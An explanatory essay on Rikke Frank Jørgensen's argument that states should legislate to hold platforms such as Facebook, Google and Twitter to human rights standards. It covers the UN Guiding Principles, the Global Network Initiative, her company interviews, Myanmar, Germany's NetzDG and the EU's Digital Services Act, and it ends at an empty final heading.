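# Rikke Frank Jørgensen's argument that human rights law should bind private technology companies

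## How human rights law treats private companies

International human rights law binds states, yet a few private companies now set the terms for billions of people's speech and privacy online. Rikke Frank Jørgensen argues that these companies' largely voluntary commitments do too little to protect users, and that states should pass laws requiring the companies to meet human rights standards. She does not claim that the companies already have duties under international law.

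Jørgensen is a senior researcher on technology and human rights at the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Her books include *Framing the Net* (2013) and the edited volume *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms* (2019). She also sits on the Danish government's expert group on tech giants and on the Danish Data Ethics Council, according to the institute's profile page *Rikke Frank Jørgensen*. The legal argument below comes mainly from her book chapter *Human Rights and Private Actors in the Online Domain* (2018).

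### The state's duty to protect

A human rights treaty is an agreement among states. Each state that joins promises to respect certain rights of the people under its jurisdiction. Companies are not parties to these treaties, so the European Court of Human Rights can hear a complaint that Denmark violated someone's freedom of expression, but not the same complaint against Google. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that protects privacy in Article 17 and expression in Article 19, also binds only states.

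The treaties still affect companies indirectly, through the obligations they place on states. The standard account is *General Comment No. 31* (2004), an interpretation of the Covenant by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors it. According to the Committee, the Covenant has no "direct horizontal effect as a matter of international law", but a state fully meets its obligations only if it also protects people against private persons and companies that would impair their rights. Lawyers call this the duty to protect, or a positive obligation. A state can breach this duty by permitting the harm, or by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish or redress it.

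This is a duty of conduct, so a state is not responsible for every abuse a company commits. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state can become responsible in two ways. If the state failed to take reasonable measures against a company's abuse, that failure is the violation. If the company was acting as an agent of the state, for instance because the state controls it or has contracted a public service out to it, the court attributes the company's act to the state.

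In human rights law, "horizontal" refers to relations between private parties, and "vertical" to relations between an individual and the state. Human rights usually acquire horizontal effect through national legislation. For example, an employee can enforce a labour law against an employer, and a customer can enforce a data protection law against a company. Jørgensen and Akhtar (2020), in *Tech Giants, Freedom of Expression and Privacy*, describe companies under such laws as indirectly subject to human rights law. The company's duty comes from the statute, and the state's treaty obligation is a reason for having the statute.

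How much a state must legislate to meet its duty to protect depends on the circumstances. In freedom of expression cases, the European Court of Human Rights weighs the kind of expression, its capacity to contribute to public debate, the nature and scope of the restriction, the other venues open to the speaker and the effect on other people's rights. In *Editorial Board of Pravoye Delo and Shtekel v. Ukraine* (2011), the court acknowledged for the first time that states must create a regulatory framework to protect journalists' freedom of expression on the internet. But as late as 2020, Jørgensen and Akhtar found, it had not explicitly considered how the tech giants affect freedom of expression, so it had not ruled on what the duty requires of a state whose citizens conduct much of their public debate on Facebook.

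### Twitter and a state-owned Twitter

Jørgensen uses Twitter (now X) to illustrate the limits of this system. To add detail to her example, suppose a user posts a crude but lawful joke about a government minister, and Twitter deletes it under its terms of service, the contract users accept when they join.

When Twitter decides what a person may say in public, Jørgensen describes it as acting in a judicial capacity. Yet international human rights law gives the user no claim against the company. The user can appeal through whatever procedure Twitter offers, or perhaps argue that the state should have legislated. American constitutional law doesn't help either, because the First Amendment restrains government and leaves private owners largely free to restrict speech on their property. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act also protects online services from liability when they restrict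 access to material.

If the state owned Twitter and deleted the same joke, the removal would be a state restriction on expression and would have to pass a three-part test: a clear law must provide for the restriction, which must also serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains each requirement.

A rule counts as law only if the public has access to it and it is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. It also may not give unlimited discretion to the officials who apply it. A company's rule against "objectionable" posts, which moderators interpret as they see fit, would probably fail this test regardless of what a particular post said.

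The only legitimate aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. A state-owned Twitter might invoke the minister's reputation, but not the preferences of advertisers or a wish to keep the site pleasant. A private company can act freely on the last two.

The state would find necessity and proportionality hardest to prove. It would have to identify the precise threat, show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat", and use the least intrusive means of averting it. The UN Human Rights Committee also places a particularly high value on uninhibited debate about public figures, and does not consider an insult to one enough to justify a penalty. Under these standards, the joke would very likely stay up.

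The user loses the same thing in both cases, but the test applies only to the second removal, because that is the only one in which a state restricts the speech.

The line between state and private responsibility is less clear in practice than in the example. State ownership alone is not enough to make a state responsible, since the Committee holds only that semi-state bodies can engage a state's responsibility "under some circumstances". A state and a private company can also both be involved in removing content. When the law requires a platform (an online service where users publish, find or exchange content) to remove illegal material, Jørgensen and Akhtar accept that the removal can amount to interference with expression, because the company is carrying out an obligation set by a state or the EU. When a state has only encouraged the removal, or has made a voluntary agreement with the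 platform, they call the state's responsibility "rather unclear".

### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* are the main international attempt to set out what companies themselves should do. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, developed them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They apply to all states and all companies but create no new obligations under international law. Their three pillars are protect, respect and remedy.

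The protect pillar sets out states' duty to protect human rights and advises them on how to carry it out. States should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, look for gaps in those laws, ensure that company law does not hinder such respect, and give companies guidance. Ruggie recommended a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. States should also make clear that they expect companies based in their territory to respect human rights everywhere, but international law does not generally require states to regulate what those companies do in other countries. This matters for platforms because several of the most powerful are American and most of their users live outside the United States.

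Under the respect pillar, every company should avoid infringing human rights and should address any harm in which it is involved. This responsibility to respect covers all internationally recognised rights and applies even where the local state neglects its own obligations. The United Nations nonetheless describes it as "distinct from issues of legal liability and enforcement", which remain largely matters for national law. To meet it, a company should publish a policy commitment, have a process for repairing harm that it causes, and carry out human rights due diligence. Due diligence has four steps:

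1. The company assesses its actual and potential effects on human rights, drawing on expert advice and consulting the people affected. This is the human rights impact assessment.
2. It integrates the findings into its work by giving someone responsibility for each problem, providing a budget and changing what it does.
3. It tracks whether the changes are working, with suitable indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company.
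4. It communicates how it is dealing with its effects, through formal reports where the risks are severe.

A company should reassess its effects before a product launch or a major policy change, and periodically in between. If it cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. Jørgensen argues that a platform's assessment has to cover its own content moderation, meaning its decisions to remove, restrict, rank or keep what users post.

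Under the remedy pillar, states must ensure that people whose rights a company has harmed within their jurisdiction can obtain an effective remedy, through the courts or by administrative or other means. Companies should help to repair the harm.

Many of the human rights standards for private companies are soft law, which means they are agreed and carry authority but no court can enforce them as law. In *Human Rights and Private Actors in the Online Domain*, Jørgensen separates the parts that restate existing obligations from those that do not.

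| Pillar | Existing obligation of states | Soft law only |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Protecting people within the state's jurisdiction against abuse by third parties, including companies | Recommendations on how to do so, such as guidance for companies |
| Respect | None | The entire pillar, including due diligence |
| Remedy | Giving people access to a remedy for abuse within the state's jurisdiction | Recommendations to companies on handling complaints and repairing harm |

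The wording reflects this difference, as states "must" protect against abuse while companies "should" respect human rights. A parliament can still make due diligence a binding duty for companies under national law.

### Privacy and expression compared

European states have used legislation of this kind for one of the two rights that concern Jørgensen most. Data protection law directly regulates what companies may do with personal information. *Google Spain* (2014) was a dispute between Google, the Spanish data protection agency and a private citizen, Mario Costeja González. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that a search engine connects scattered information, which lets anyone build a more or less detailed profile of a person. It held that people can, under certain conditions, have a search engine remove links to pages containing information about them that is no longer relevant,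 even if the pages themselves are lawful.

Google itself bore the duty in that case, but under Spanish data protection legislation that gave effect to an EU directive. The ruling is therefore not evidence that companies owe duties under human rights treaties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, also imposes duties directly on private companies, as well as on public bodies. It limits how much personal data they may collect and what they may use it for, and gives individuals rights to see their data and have it corrected or erased. The court later held in *CNIL v. Google* that its earlier ruling does not oblige Google to remove links for users outside the EU.

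Jørgensen found no comparable protection for lawful speech in 2018. Neither the United States nor Europe had rules to prevent major platforms' own content moderation from harming freedom of expression, though the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 later changed this in Europe. Jørgensen and Akhtar read the right to expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as binding only states, so it did not fill the gap. Existing rules tended to encourage platforms to delete posts when in doubt. Under the EU's Directive on electronic commerce, a platform that learned of illegal content had to remove it or risk liability, and US copyright law worked similarly. Platforms faced no equivalent penalty for wrongly deleting lawful posts.

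The contrast between privacy and expression has some basis in the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee listed privacy, whose guarantees "must be protected by law", among its examples of areas where the treaty itself calls for states to deal with private conduct. The Committee did not list expression, although states' general duty to protect rights covers it too.

Jørgensen argues that Europe had shown that a binding rule for private companies was legally possible, but had written one only for personal data. Even for personal data, protection was limited, because the United States had no general data protection law when she wrote, and she considered it a tremendous challenge to hold companies to the European one.

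### Why platforms differ from earlier private forums

Jørgensen accepts that public debate has always taken place partly on private property, in coffeehouses and in newspapers. She argues that platforms still need special treatment because the present situation differs in scope and character.

Platforms differ from the commercial press partly in size. The *New York Times* website had nearly 31 million unique visitors a month in 2013. YouTube had a billion a month in 2014, or about as many in a day as the newspaper had in a month. Size alone proves little, since states have long dealt with powerful media owners, and the UN Human Rights Committee already calls on them to prevent undue dominance by private media groups. But the commercial press worked under media law and fairly clear expectations about its role in society, and Jørgensen observes that platforms developed without either.

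There are also, in Jørgensen's phrase, no public streets on the internet. American law strongly protects speech in streets and parks because the public has traditionally held them in common. A speaker turned away from a shopping centre could still speak on the pavement outside. Online, nearly every place where people gather belongs to a company, which can set its own conditions. The doctrine is American, but the concern also applies in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights considers the availability of other venues, among other factors, when deciding how far a state's duty extends.

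Unlike café owners, the large platforms make money by recording what users say, search for and like, and using it to target advertisements, so that users' expression becomes the product. Jørgensen quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who compares the companies to feudal lords and their users to tenant farmers producing data for them to sell. She concedes that the analogy may seem extreme, and she does not object to advertising as such. But she is disturbed that people have so few ways to take part in political or cultural life without agreeing to this use of their data.

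Jørgensen draws on Emily Laidlaw for the legal consequences. Laidlaw, a legal scholar, classifies internet companies as gatekeepers according to their effect on democratic life. People must go through macro gatekeepers, such as internet service providers and major search engines, to use the internet. Authority gatekeepers, such as Facebook and Wikipedia, control a lot of traffic, but people can use the internet without them. Micro gatekeepers, such as certain news sites, are less important sources of information but still support debate of democratic significance. Laidlaw proposes that a company's human rights obligations should grow as it gains the kind of influence over democratic life that traditionally belonged to public bodies. She measures this influence by the company's reach and by how deeply its service is embedded in democratic culture.

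This goes further than the UN Guiding Principles, under which every company has the same responsibility to respect human rights and only the means of meeting it vary with the company's size and the severity of the harm. Jørgensen uses Laidlaw's scheme to ask whether the law should treat platforms as a special class of public interest companies, and whether their power should strengthen the state's obligation to legislate. Ruggie had discussed the issue only briefly, using prisons as his example, and she found little guidance in his work.

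## The case for voluntary responsibility and Jørgensen's case against it

Ruggie had practical reasons for leaving companies' responsibility to respect human rights to soft law. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Business groups and many states opposed the draft, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to adopt it. Ruggie took up his post in 2005 and wanted a standard that both states and companies would accept. He argued that a treaty would take many years to negotiate, and that governments could use the negotiations to justify delaying other measures. It was also unclear who would enforce a treaty against companies.

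His approach won wide support from both groups. It also covered more than earlier corporate social responsibility schemes. According to *Human Rights and Private Actors in the Online Domain*, those schemes dealt mainly with working conditions, the environment and local communities, and paid little attention to civil and political rights. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, had made businesses responsible for human rights within their "sphere of influence", a term that international standards did not define in detail. Ruggie instead asked how a company's conduct affects people's rights, which is a demanding question for a platform with more than a billion users.

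### Social pressure and resistance to governments

Companies do respond to pressure other than law. Jørgensen acknowledges that many empirical studies have found social factors, inside and outside a company, that affect its behaviour. Jillian York and Ethan Zuckerman describe an example in their chapter of the volume that Jørgensen edited. In 2016 Facebook removed *The Terror of War*, the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, from the page of a Norwegian news editor. Users, campaign groups and the media protested, and Facebook restored the picture and changed its policy. But the photograph was famous and the page belonged to an editor, so someone whose ordinary joke about a minister is removed can't expect a similar international outcry.

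Voluntary commitments are also useful where the government is the threat. Yahoo once gave Chinese authorities information that identified a journalist, whom they then imprisoned, and Google launched a censored search engine in China. These incidents led to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a voluntary body of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics founded in 2008. Its member companies promise to protect users' expression and privacy when governments make demands that conflict with international standards. The GNI (2016) reported that its members had questioned overbroad requests, sometimes in local courts, and had refused some in full or in part. Human Rights First, an American campaign group that helped establish the GNI, argued that such initiatives can guide and assess companies where governments are unable or unwilling to regulate. Jørgensen accepts that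 a lack of regulation may protect rights under a repressive state, but says this doesn't resolve the problem in democracies.

Jeffrey Rosen, an American lawyer and commentator, preferred to have company lawyers rather than governments decide what people may say online, even in democracies. In 2012 he had described the large platforms as having more power over online speech than any king. By March 2016 he admired the way Monica Bickert of Facebook and Juniper Downs of Google were handling that power. Both faced pressure from Europe and from society to remove more speech, and Rosen thought they were trying to uphold the American principle that speech stays up unless it is intended to cause harm. If someone had to decide, he preferred them to a government or to an international body in which China and Russia led the calls for repression.

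Rosen's comparison assumes that a government would take over the decisions. Under Jørgensen's proposal, companies would keep moderating, but the law would hold them to human rights standards. Rosen's argument also depends on trust in two particular people, and a company's staff, policies or owner can change.

### The interviews at Google and Facebook

Much of Jørgensen's evidence against the voluntary approach comes from a two-year study of how staff at Google and Facebook understood human rights. She conducted 21 interviews, 13 at Google and eight at Facebook, mostly in 2015, and analysed 20 public talks and testimonies along with the companies' policies. Most interviewees worked on policy, though she also met technical and legal staff. In an early summary of the study, *How platforms make sense of human rights*, Jørgensen says that two interviewees had left their company and that she put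 scholars' and activists' criticisms to staff directly.

Jørgensen's central finding is that staff saw governments as the threat to users' rights and did not treat the companies' own content moderation or data collection as a human rights issue. She groups what they told her into three recurring narratives about the company's role.

In the first narrative, Google and Facebook protect their users against governments. When Jørgensen asked about threats to human rights, every interviewee mentioned government action, such as blocking a service or demanding user data. Staff had a careful procedure for checking whether a government request came from a legitimate authority, had a valid legal basis and was proportionate. These checks are close to the three-part test that binds states.

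Google and Facebook staff applied no such test when enforcing their companies' own rules, even though most removals happened that way. Users flagged more than a million Facebook posts a day, and Google reported removing 92 million YouTube videos in 2015 for violating its terms of service. One Facebook employee agreed that removals affect the scope of expression, but added, "We take decisions on a specific product." A Google employee said the company did not want bomb-making material on its services, although American law protects it as speech. A platform can have good reasons to remove lawful material, but Jørgensen objects that staff did not think the company had to answer for the effect on users' expression.

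The second narrative is about companies helping law enforcement. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid reports within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. EU law defines illegal hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. But under the code, a company assesses a reported post against its own community standards, and against national law only "where necessary". A company can therefore remove a post that is lawful in the user's country, without court review and with the approval of European governments.

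Public policy staff at both companies welcomed the code as a continuation of their existing work. Richard Allan of Facebook had already argued in 2013 that it was unrealistic to expect the police and courts to intervene in every dispute online. He had a point, given a million reports a day, but the courts' lack of capacity does not explain why a company's definition of hate speech should take priority over the legal one. The code's legal form was also a problem. Jørgensen and Akhtar think a voluntary agreement between a state and a platform is unlikely to count as the clear law that the three-part test requires.

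In the third narrative, privacy means that users control what they share. In a 2016 conference paper, *Negotiating boundaries*, Jørgensen writes that Facebook users could share a post with everyone, friends of friends, friends or only themselves. Google offered a privacy dashboard and a private browsing mode. Users could choose not to see personalised advertisements, but could not opt out of the advertising model without leaving the service. None of the interviewees connected privacy with collecting less data, although data minimisation is an established principle of EU law. One Facebook employee saw no conflict between privacy and the business model "provided individual users are in control".

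Both companies nevertheless had extensive internal privacy checks, which every new product had to pass before release. At Google, the technical lead on a project had to document how it would collect, use, share and delete information. Jørgensen describes the checks as systems for complying with European data protection rules, and attributes the companies' attention to privacy partly to the many European legal cases. This supports her view that binding law changes what companies do. But staff still did not see collecting data on this scale as a privacy problem in itself, which suggests a limit to the law's effect.

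In a journal article on the study, Jørgensen compares the companies' outlook with the United States' online freedom agenda, which presents the internet as a liberating force and human rights mainly as safeguards against repressive governments.

### The Global Network Initiative's standards

The GNI's written standards have the same emphasis, and they do not depend on what interviewees chose to tell a researcher. The companies' commitments apply "when confronted with government demands, laws and regulations". They would apply if the minister in the earlier example asked a member company to delete the joke, but not if a moderator deleted it under the terms of service. The UN Guiding Principles cover both cases.

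The gap is similar for privacy. The GNI's guidelines on data collection deal with the risks of operating in a particular country, such as a government demand for the data. In 2015 Belgian researchers concluded that Facebook was using its social plug-ins, such as the buttons on other websites, to process data about people who were not Facebook users, without the necessary consent. No government had asked for this tracking, so it fell outside the standards.

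Jørgensen considers it paradoxical to expect the best limits on data collection from companies that earn their money from personal data. A company may push back hard against a government that wants its users' data, but it is less likely to judge its own business critically. The conflict of interest is less direct for freedom of expression, where companies remove lawful posts because they fear liability, because governments press them to, or because the posts break the companies' own rules.

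In July 2016 the Global Network Initiative (GNI) announced that all five member companies assessed, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo, complied with its principles, meaning that they were making "good faith efforts" to implement the principles and to improve over time. The assessors examined 59 cases, all government requests for user data or content removal. The GNI also reported that companies were making wider use of human rights impact assessments, including in product design and mergers. But the process did not comprehensively assess how each company's own moderation and data collection affected its users, which the UN Guiding Principles would require.

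Jørgensen also objects that the companies had influence over their own assessment. The GNI set the terms and approved the assessors, and the board that decided whether a company had passed included representatives of other member companies. The assessors' full reports were confidential, and a company only had to consider their recommendations. The GNI has a reasonable case for some secrecy, although it prevents outsiders from checking the result. On its page *Assessment Reports*, the GNI explains that it combines cases, and anonymises some, so that companies can keep resisting governments. The GNI went further than the UN Guiding Principles in one respect, by requiring an independent assessor.

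Remedies were another weakness. The GNI's critics pointed out that it had no remedy mechanism, and Jørgensen found few ways for users to challenge a platform's decision. Jørgensen and Akhtar add that users often did not know whether a platform had removed a post because it was illegal or because it broke the platform's own rules, which makes it hard to know what to challenge.

Like the companies, the European Commission's guide to applying the UN Guiding Principles in the technology sector concentrated on pressure from governments and left out companies' own moderation and tracking.

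### Facebook in Myanmar

Events in Myanmar show how much harm such standards can fail to cover. Facebook expanded there in 2014 and grew from 2 million to 30 million users in three years, while the conflict between the military and the Rohingya minority escalated into ethnic cleansing. According to a UN report that Jørgensen and Akhtar cite, Facebook was useful to people who wanted to spread hatred. Many posts that Facebook's own guidelines prohibited stayed up, partly because the company had too few employees who knew the language.

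Facebook had belonged to the GNI since 2013 and passed the GNI's assessment in the middle of this growth. Its main failure in Myanmar was in enforcing its own rules, which that assessment did not cover. Facebook later commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its role in the country, but it was published only in 2018, after the ethnic cleansing. The UN Guiding Principles call for such assessments to be done in advance.

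Myanmar also complicates Jørgensen's argument. Much of her concern is that platforms remove too much lawful speech, but Facebook removed too little harmful content there. An assessment of moderation has to look for both kinds of harm, and may well lead a company to delete more.

### The limits of the interview evidence

Jørgensen had trouble gaining access to either company, and staff repeatedly referred her to a single point of contact. She struggled to get answers beyond published policies, and staff described internal procedures, such as how they escalate difficult removal decisions, only in general terms. She could not record the conversations, so readers depend on her notes and selection of quotations.

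The choice of interviewees may also have affected the result. Many of them worked on public policy or took part in the GNI, and people who deal with governments for a living are likely to think of governments first when asked about human rights. Moderators, advertising staff or engineers might have answered differently, as might staff at other companies. The interviews are also more than ten years old.

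The study is therefore better evidence of the two companies' official position than of what their staff privately thought. The official position is important to Jørgensen's argument because a voluntary commitment covers only what the company agrees to include. The GNI's documents support her account of that position independently of the interviews.

### What has changed since 2016

The clearest change is at Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, which in March 2021 adopted a corporate human rights policy that commits it to the UN Guiding Principles. It had already set up the Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals about content. When Jørgensen and Akhtar described the plan in 2020, the board was to have 40 members and consider only posts that Facebook had removed. Critics compared it to a private tribunal without the procedural rules that bind public bodies. The board has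 since also taken cases about posts that Meta left up, and it judges Meta's decisions by international standards on expression, including the three-part test.

Jørgensen's central finding therefore no longer describes the official position of Meta, which now accepts that its own moderation is a human rights issue. But the board's authority comes from Meta, which has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts and can still reject its policy recommendations.

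These commitments were tested in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without making public what human rights due diligence, if any, it had done beforehand. The UN Guiding Principles call for an assessment before such a change. The board could criticise Meta publicly and recommend that it study the effects, but could not stop the changes. In a report on its European services in the second half of 2025, Meta (2026) said that it was still evaluating how its January 2025 announcements applied to its products.

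The GNI has also widened its work. Its fourth round of assessments covered 11 companies, with 114 interviews and 88 cases, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). In November 2025 it announced a report on content moderation and due diligence as well as government demands, in *New Report from GNI's Learning Series on Content Moderation* (2025). That is some movement towards the subjects that Jørgensen said it neglected, though no one assesses companies against a learning series report. Under the GNI's current assessment toolkit, companies still select their own assessors.

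The best source for comparing companies across the industry is Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025), which reports the seventh edition of an index of companies' published policies and practices. Rebecca MacKinnon, a co-founder of the GNI, launched the index in 2015. Jørgensen sat on the organisation's advisory board in 2016, according to a conference biography, re:publica's *Rikke Frank Joergensen*. The index measures what companies disclose, which is not always what they do.

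In 2015 the index gave Google 65% and Facebook 41%. In 2025 none of its 14 companies scored above 50%. The organisation added new standards on algorithms and targeted advertising in 2020, so Google's lower score does not show that it got worse. Most scores had risen since the previous edition in 2022. Meta, for example, explained more about how its algorithms rank and recommend content, and had turned on end-to-end encryption by default in Messenger and Instagram chats.

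The remaining gaps are largely the ones Jørgensen identified. American companies still disclosed more about government requests than about private ones, as they had for a decade. Some of the largest companies did not regularly assess how enforcing their own policies, or targeting advertisements, affected users' rights. Only Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that it was assessing the effects of targeted advertising, and it was unclear whether it did so systematically. Meta and Microsoft had become less open about such assessments. In this respect the latest results support her conclusion that voluntary standards are insufficient, even though companies now use more human rights language.

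X, formerly Twitter, has the worst record. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it eliminated its human rights team, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and removed many of the reports it had issued since 2011. Its overall decline was the largest Ranking Digital Rights had recorded in the history of its index. Twitter had won praise for resisting governments' orders to block accounts, but under Musk it complied with a larger share of their demands. This weakens the case for the voluntary approach where it had seemed strongest, because the company resisted governments only as long as its owners wanted it to. The UN Guiding Principles gave users no way to hold the new owner to the old commitments.

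## The binding rules Jørgensen wants states to make

Unlike Twitter's voluntary commitments, a statute continues to bind a platform after its owner changes. Jørgensen's support for such statutes became firmer between 2018 and 2024, as the EU moved from encouraging companies to regulating them by law.

### How her position developed

In *Human Rights and Private Actors in the Online Domain* (2018), Jørgensen concluded that the voluntary approach "seems insufficient" for the billions of people who use the platforms. She left open whether the duty to protect obliges states to legislate for major platforms, but she called authoritative human rights guidance urgent.

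Jørgensen also thought states were unlikely to act together. American law concentrates on stopping the government from interfering with speech, while European states accept that they may have to regulate private parties. The two sides disagreed about which speech to protect and had no common standard for personal data. Europe could still act alone by requiring platforms to check that each removal met human rights criteria under the standards of the user's country. She expected companies to resist, but pointed out that they already had country-by-country procedures for removing unlawful posts.

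By 2020 Jørgensen and Marya Akhtar were describing the tech giants as operating in "a regulatory void in several areas". The void was only partial, because data protection law already applied to these companies. Jørgensen and Akhtar considered it unsettled whether the law should require companies to protect lawful speech, and whether states had a positive obligation to regulate its removal. They were more definite that minimum requirements "could, and should, be imposed" for automated systems that filter or select content. In *New book*, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' announcement of her 2019 volume, Jørgensen observed that many had long relied on self-regulation but that pressure for legislation was growing.

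Jørgensen set out a fuller position in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Social Media Platforms* (2021), an essay written shortly after Twitter banned Donald Trump. She wrote that states had translated human rights into binding national rules on workers' rights, child protection and the environment, but not on the role of the tech giants.

Jørgensen wrote a later essay, *Tech-giganter og menneskerettigheder* ("Tech giants and human rights"), for a Danish national study of power after the EU had adopted the DSA and the AI Act. In it, she calls the current relation between the companies' power and their responsibility untenable. She welcomes the new laws because they require companies to assess their effects on fundamental rights and document how they protect those rights. But she expects that how much the laws help people will depend on supervision and enforcement.

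### What the rules should secure

Jørgensen makes her demands across these texts and her institute's recommendations. She supports a proposal by the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert, that companies use the standards that bind states when deciding which posts to remove. Twitter would then have to apply the three-part test before deleting the joke about the minister. International law doesn't require this of Twitter, so without legislation the proposal remains a recommendation.

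Jørgensen favors human rights standards because they give companies one baseline across many countries, including those whose own laws undermine rights, and grounds for resisting governments' excessive demands. The standards also allow restrictions on incitement and on harassment meant to silence people, so platforms that followed them could still remove such content.

Jørgensen and Akhtar distinguish deciding whether a post is illegal from removing it. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state may order Facebook to remove content already declared illegal, along with equivalent content, as long as Facebook does not have to make an independent assessment. If a state leaves the legal assessment to a company, Jørgensen and Akhtar want the state at least to supervise the company's decisions for compliance with human rights law.

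The institute applies the same distinction to upload filters, which block material before it appears. It accepts them for content that has already been assessed as illegal, but opposes them for new content if the company has otherwise taken reasonable measures. Jørgensen and Akhtar accept that automated searches can be necessary in cases like the 2019 attack on a mosque in Christchurch, when copies of the attacker's video spread in many versions faster than platforms could remove them.

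Jørgensen wants due diligence to cover all of a company's operations and products, including how it handles copyright complaints. At a minimum, the institute wants a company that removes a post to tell the user, explain the basis for the decision and allow a reasonable period for objections. Jørgensen and Akhtar also wanted formal requirements for what platforms disclose in transparency reports, which no statute then required them to publish.

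Europe already had many of the rules Jørgensen wanted for personal data, but she and Akhtar say the platforms' business model strains the General Data Protection Regulation. Companies state their purposes for collecting data very broadly, and the consent they rely on is often neither informed nor freely given, though it should be both. In her essay for the power study, Jørgensen stresses that the limits on the purpose and quantity of data collection apply whatever a user has consented to. France's data protection agency fined Google €50 million in 2019 for breaches that included its handling of consent, but several years later Jørgensen still found no effective protection against social media companies' data collection.

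### Germany's NetzDG

Jørgensen considers some laws that bind platforms dangerous. Her main example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days, with fines of up to €50 million. The Future of Free Speech (2022), an advocacy group, reports that the offences covered included insult, incitement and religious defamation, and that the model spread to more than twenty countries.

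Insult is a crime in Germany, so a moderator has to judge whether the joke about the minister is a criminal insult. If the network wrongly leaves the joke up, the mistake may count towards a fine, but NetzDG imposes no penalty for wrongly deleting it. A moderator with little time and many other complaints will therefore be inclined to delete. The study *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* calls such laws "new school speech regulation", a term from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, because they put pressure on the intermediary instead of the speaker.

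Jørgensen finds it understandable that Germany wants unlawful content removed quickly. But a court can take weeks or months to decide a single case because so much depends on context, while the companies must decide thousands within hours. She therefore sees a substantial risk that they will remove lawful posts. Her argument rests on the companies' incentives, and her essay gives no count of posts wrongly removed. German authorities also reserved fines mainly for systematic failures, which should have made individual mistakes less costly than the maximum penalty suggests.

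A state that removes speech itself has to provide independent judicial review, oversight and a way to complain. Under NetzDG, the state had companies make the decisions without these protections, and Jørgensen objects to this regardless of how many lawful posts were removed. She argues that a state which requires companies to judge whether content is unlawful remains responsible for protecting freedom of expression, and that existing laws had not met this obligation. Jørgensen and Zuleta (2020) had similarly criticised EU policy in *Private Governance of Freedom of Expression on Social Media Platforms*, arguing that it encouraged and legitimised private control over speech.

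A French law passed in May 2020 also set a 24-hour deadline for removing hate speech, with fines of up to €1.25 million. The following month, France's Constitutional Council ruled that the law restricted expression unnecessarily and disproportionately. Germany kept NetzDG but amended it in 2021 to let users ask a network to reconsider a decision. It repealed most of the law in May 2024, by which time the DSA covered the same subject.

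### The Digital Services Act

Jørgensen assessed the DSA in May 2023, before most of its duties applied, in a policy brief for the Crown Princess Mary Center at the University of Copenhagen. She thought it was a clear improvement but left several problems unsolved.

If a platform now removes the joke about the minister, it must clearly tell the user and explain why, whether it considers the post illegal or against its own terms. The same applies if it suspends the account or secretly makes the post less visible (shadow banning). The user can complain to the platform and take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. These rules provide many of the remedies that Jørgensen and Akhtar found missing in 2020.

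Platforms must also take fundamental rights into account when they enforce their terms. According to *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation*, EU law previously placed no explicit duty on platforms to build these rights into their terms, except in a rule on terrorist content. But the DSA still lets platforms ban lawful material by contract. It does not subject every removal to the three-part test, so it protects lawful speech less than the standards Jørgensen supported in 2021.

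Very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the heaviest duties. They must analyse and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to freedom of expression, elections and children. They must also offer a way of selecting content that does not rely on profiling the user. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

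Jørgensen's main reservation about the DSA was that platforms must still act on reports of illegal content "without undue delay", which may lead them to delete lawful posts as a precaution. She had identified the same problem in NetzDG, although the DSA has no 24-hour deadline and has more safeguards. She also found it unclear when a platform becomes liable alongside the user who posted illegal content, and recommended that Danish prosecutors bring test cases.

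Jørgensen also saw weaknesses in how the law would be applied. The out-of-court bodies cannot make binding decisions, so she asked platforms to follow their decisions voluntarily, and she asked the bodies to base those decisions on human rights. Her institute had earlier proposed a Danish board, chaired by a judge, to review selected cases that raised questions of principle. She wanted national regulators to have human rights expertise and the European Commission to set criteria for the platforms' risk analyses. She also warned that users might struggle to opt out of profiling, because authorities had found it hard to enforce data protection law against the same companies.

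Finally, Jørgensen objected that the DSA's due diligence covered only selected risks on the largest platforms. The EU was then negotiating a broader law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. Her institute wanted it to cover companies of every size, with requirements that varied with the risk. But the directive adopted in 2024 covered EU companies only if they had more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In December 2025 the EU's legislators agreed to raise these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, drop the planned EU-wide rules on civil liability, and delay compliance until July 2029. The directive will still cover the biggest technology companies, but it will not require human rights due diligence from smaller ones.

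### Enforcement of the DSA to late 2026

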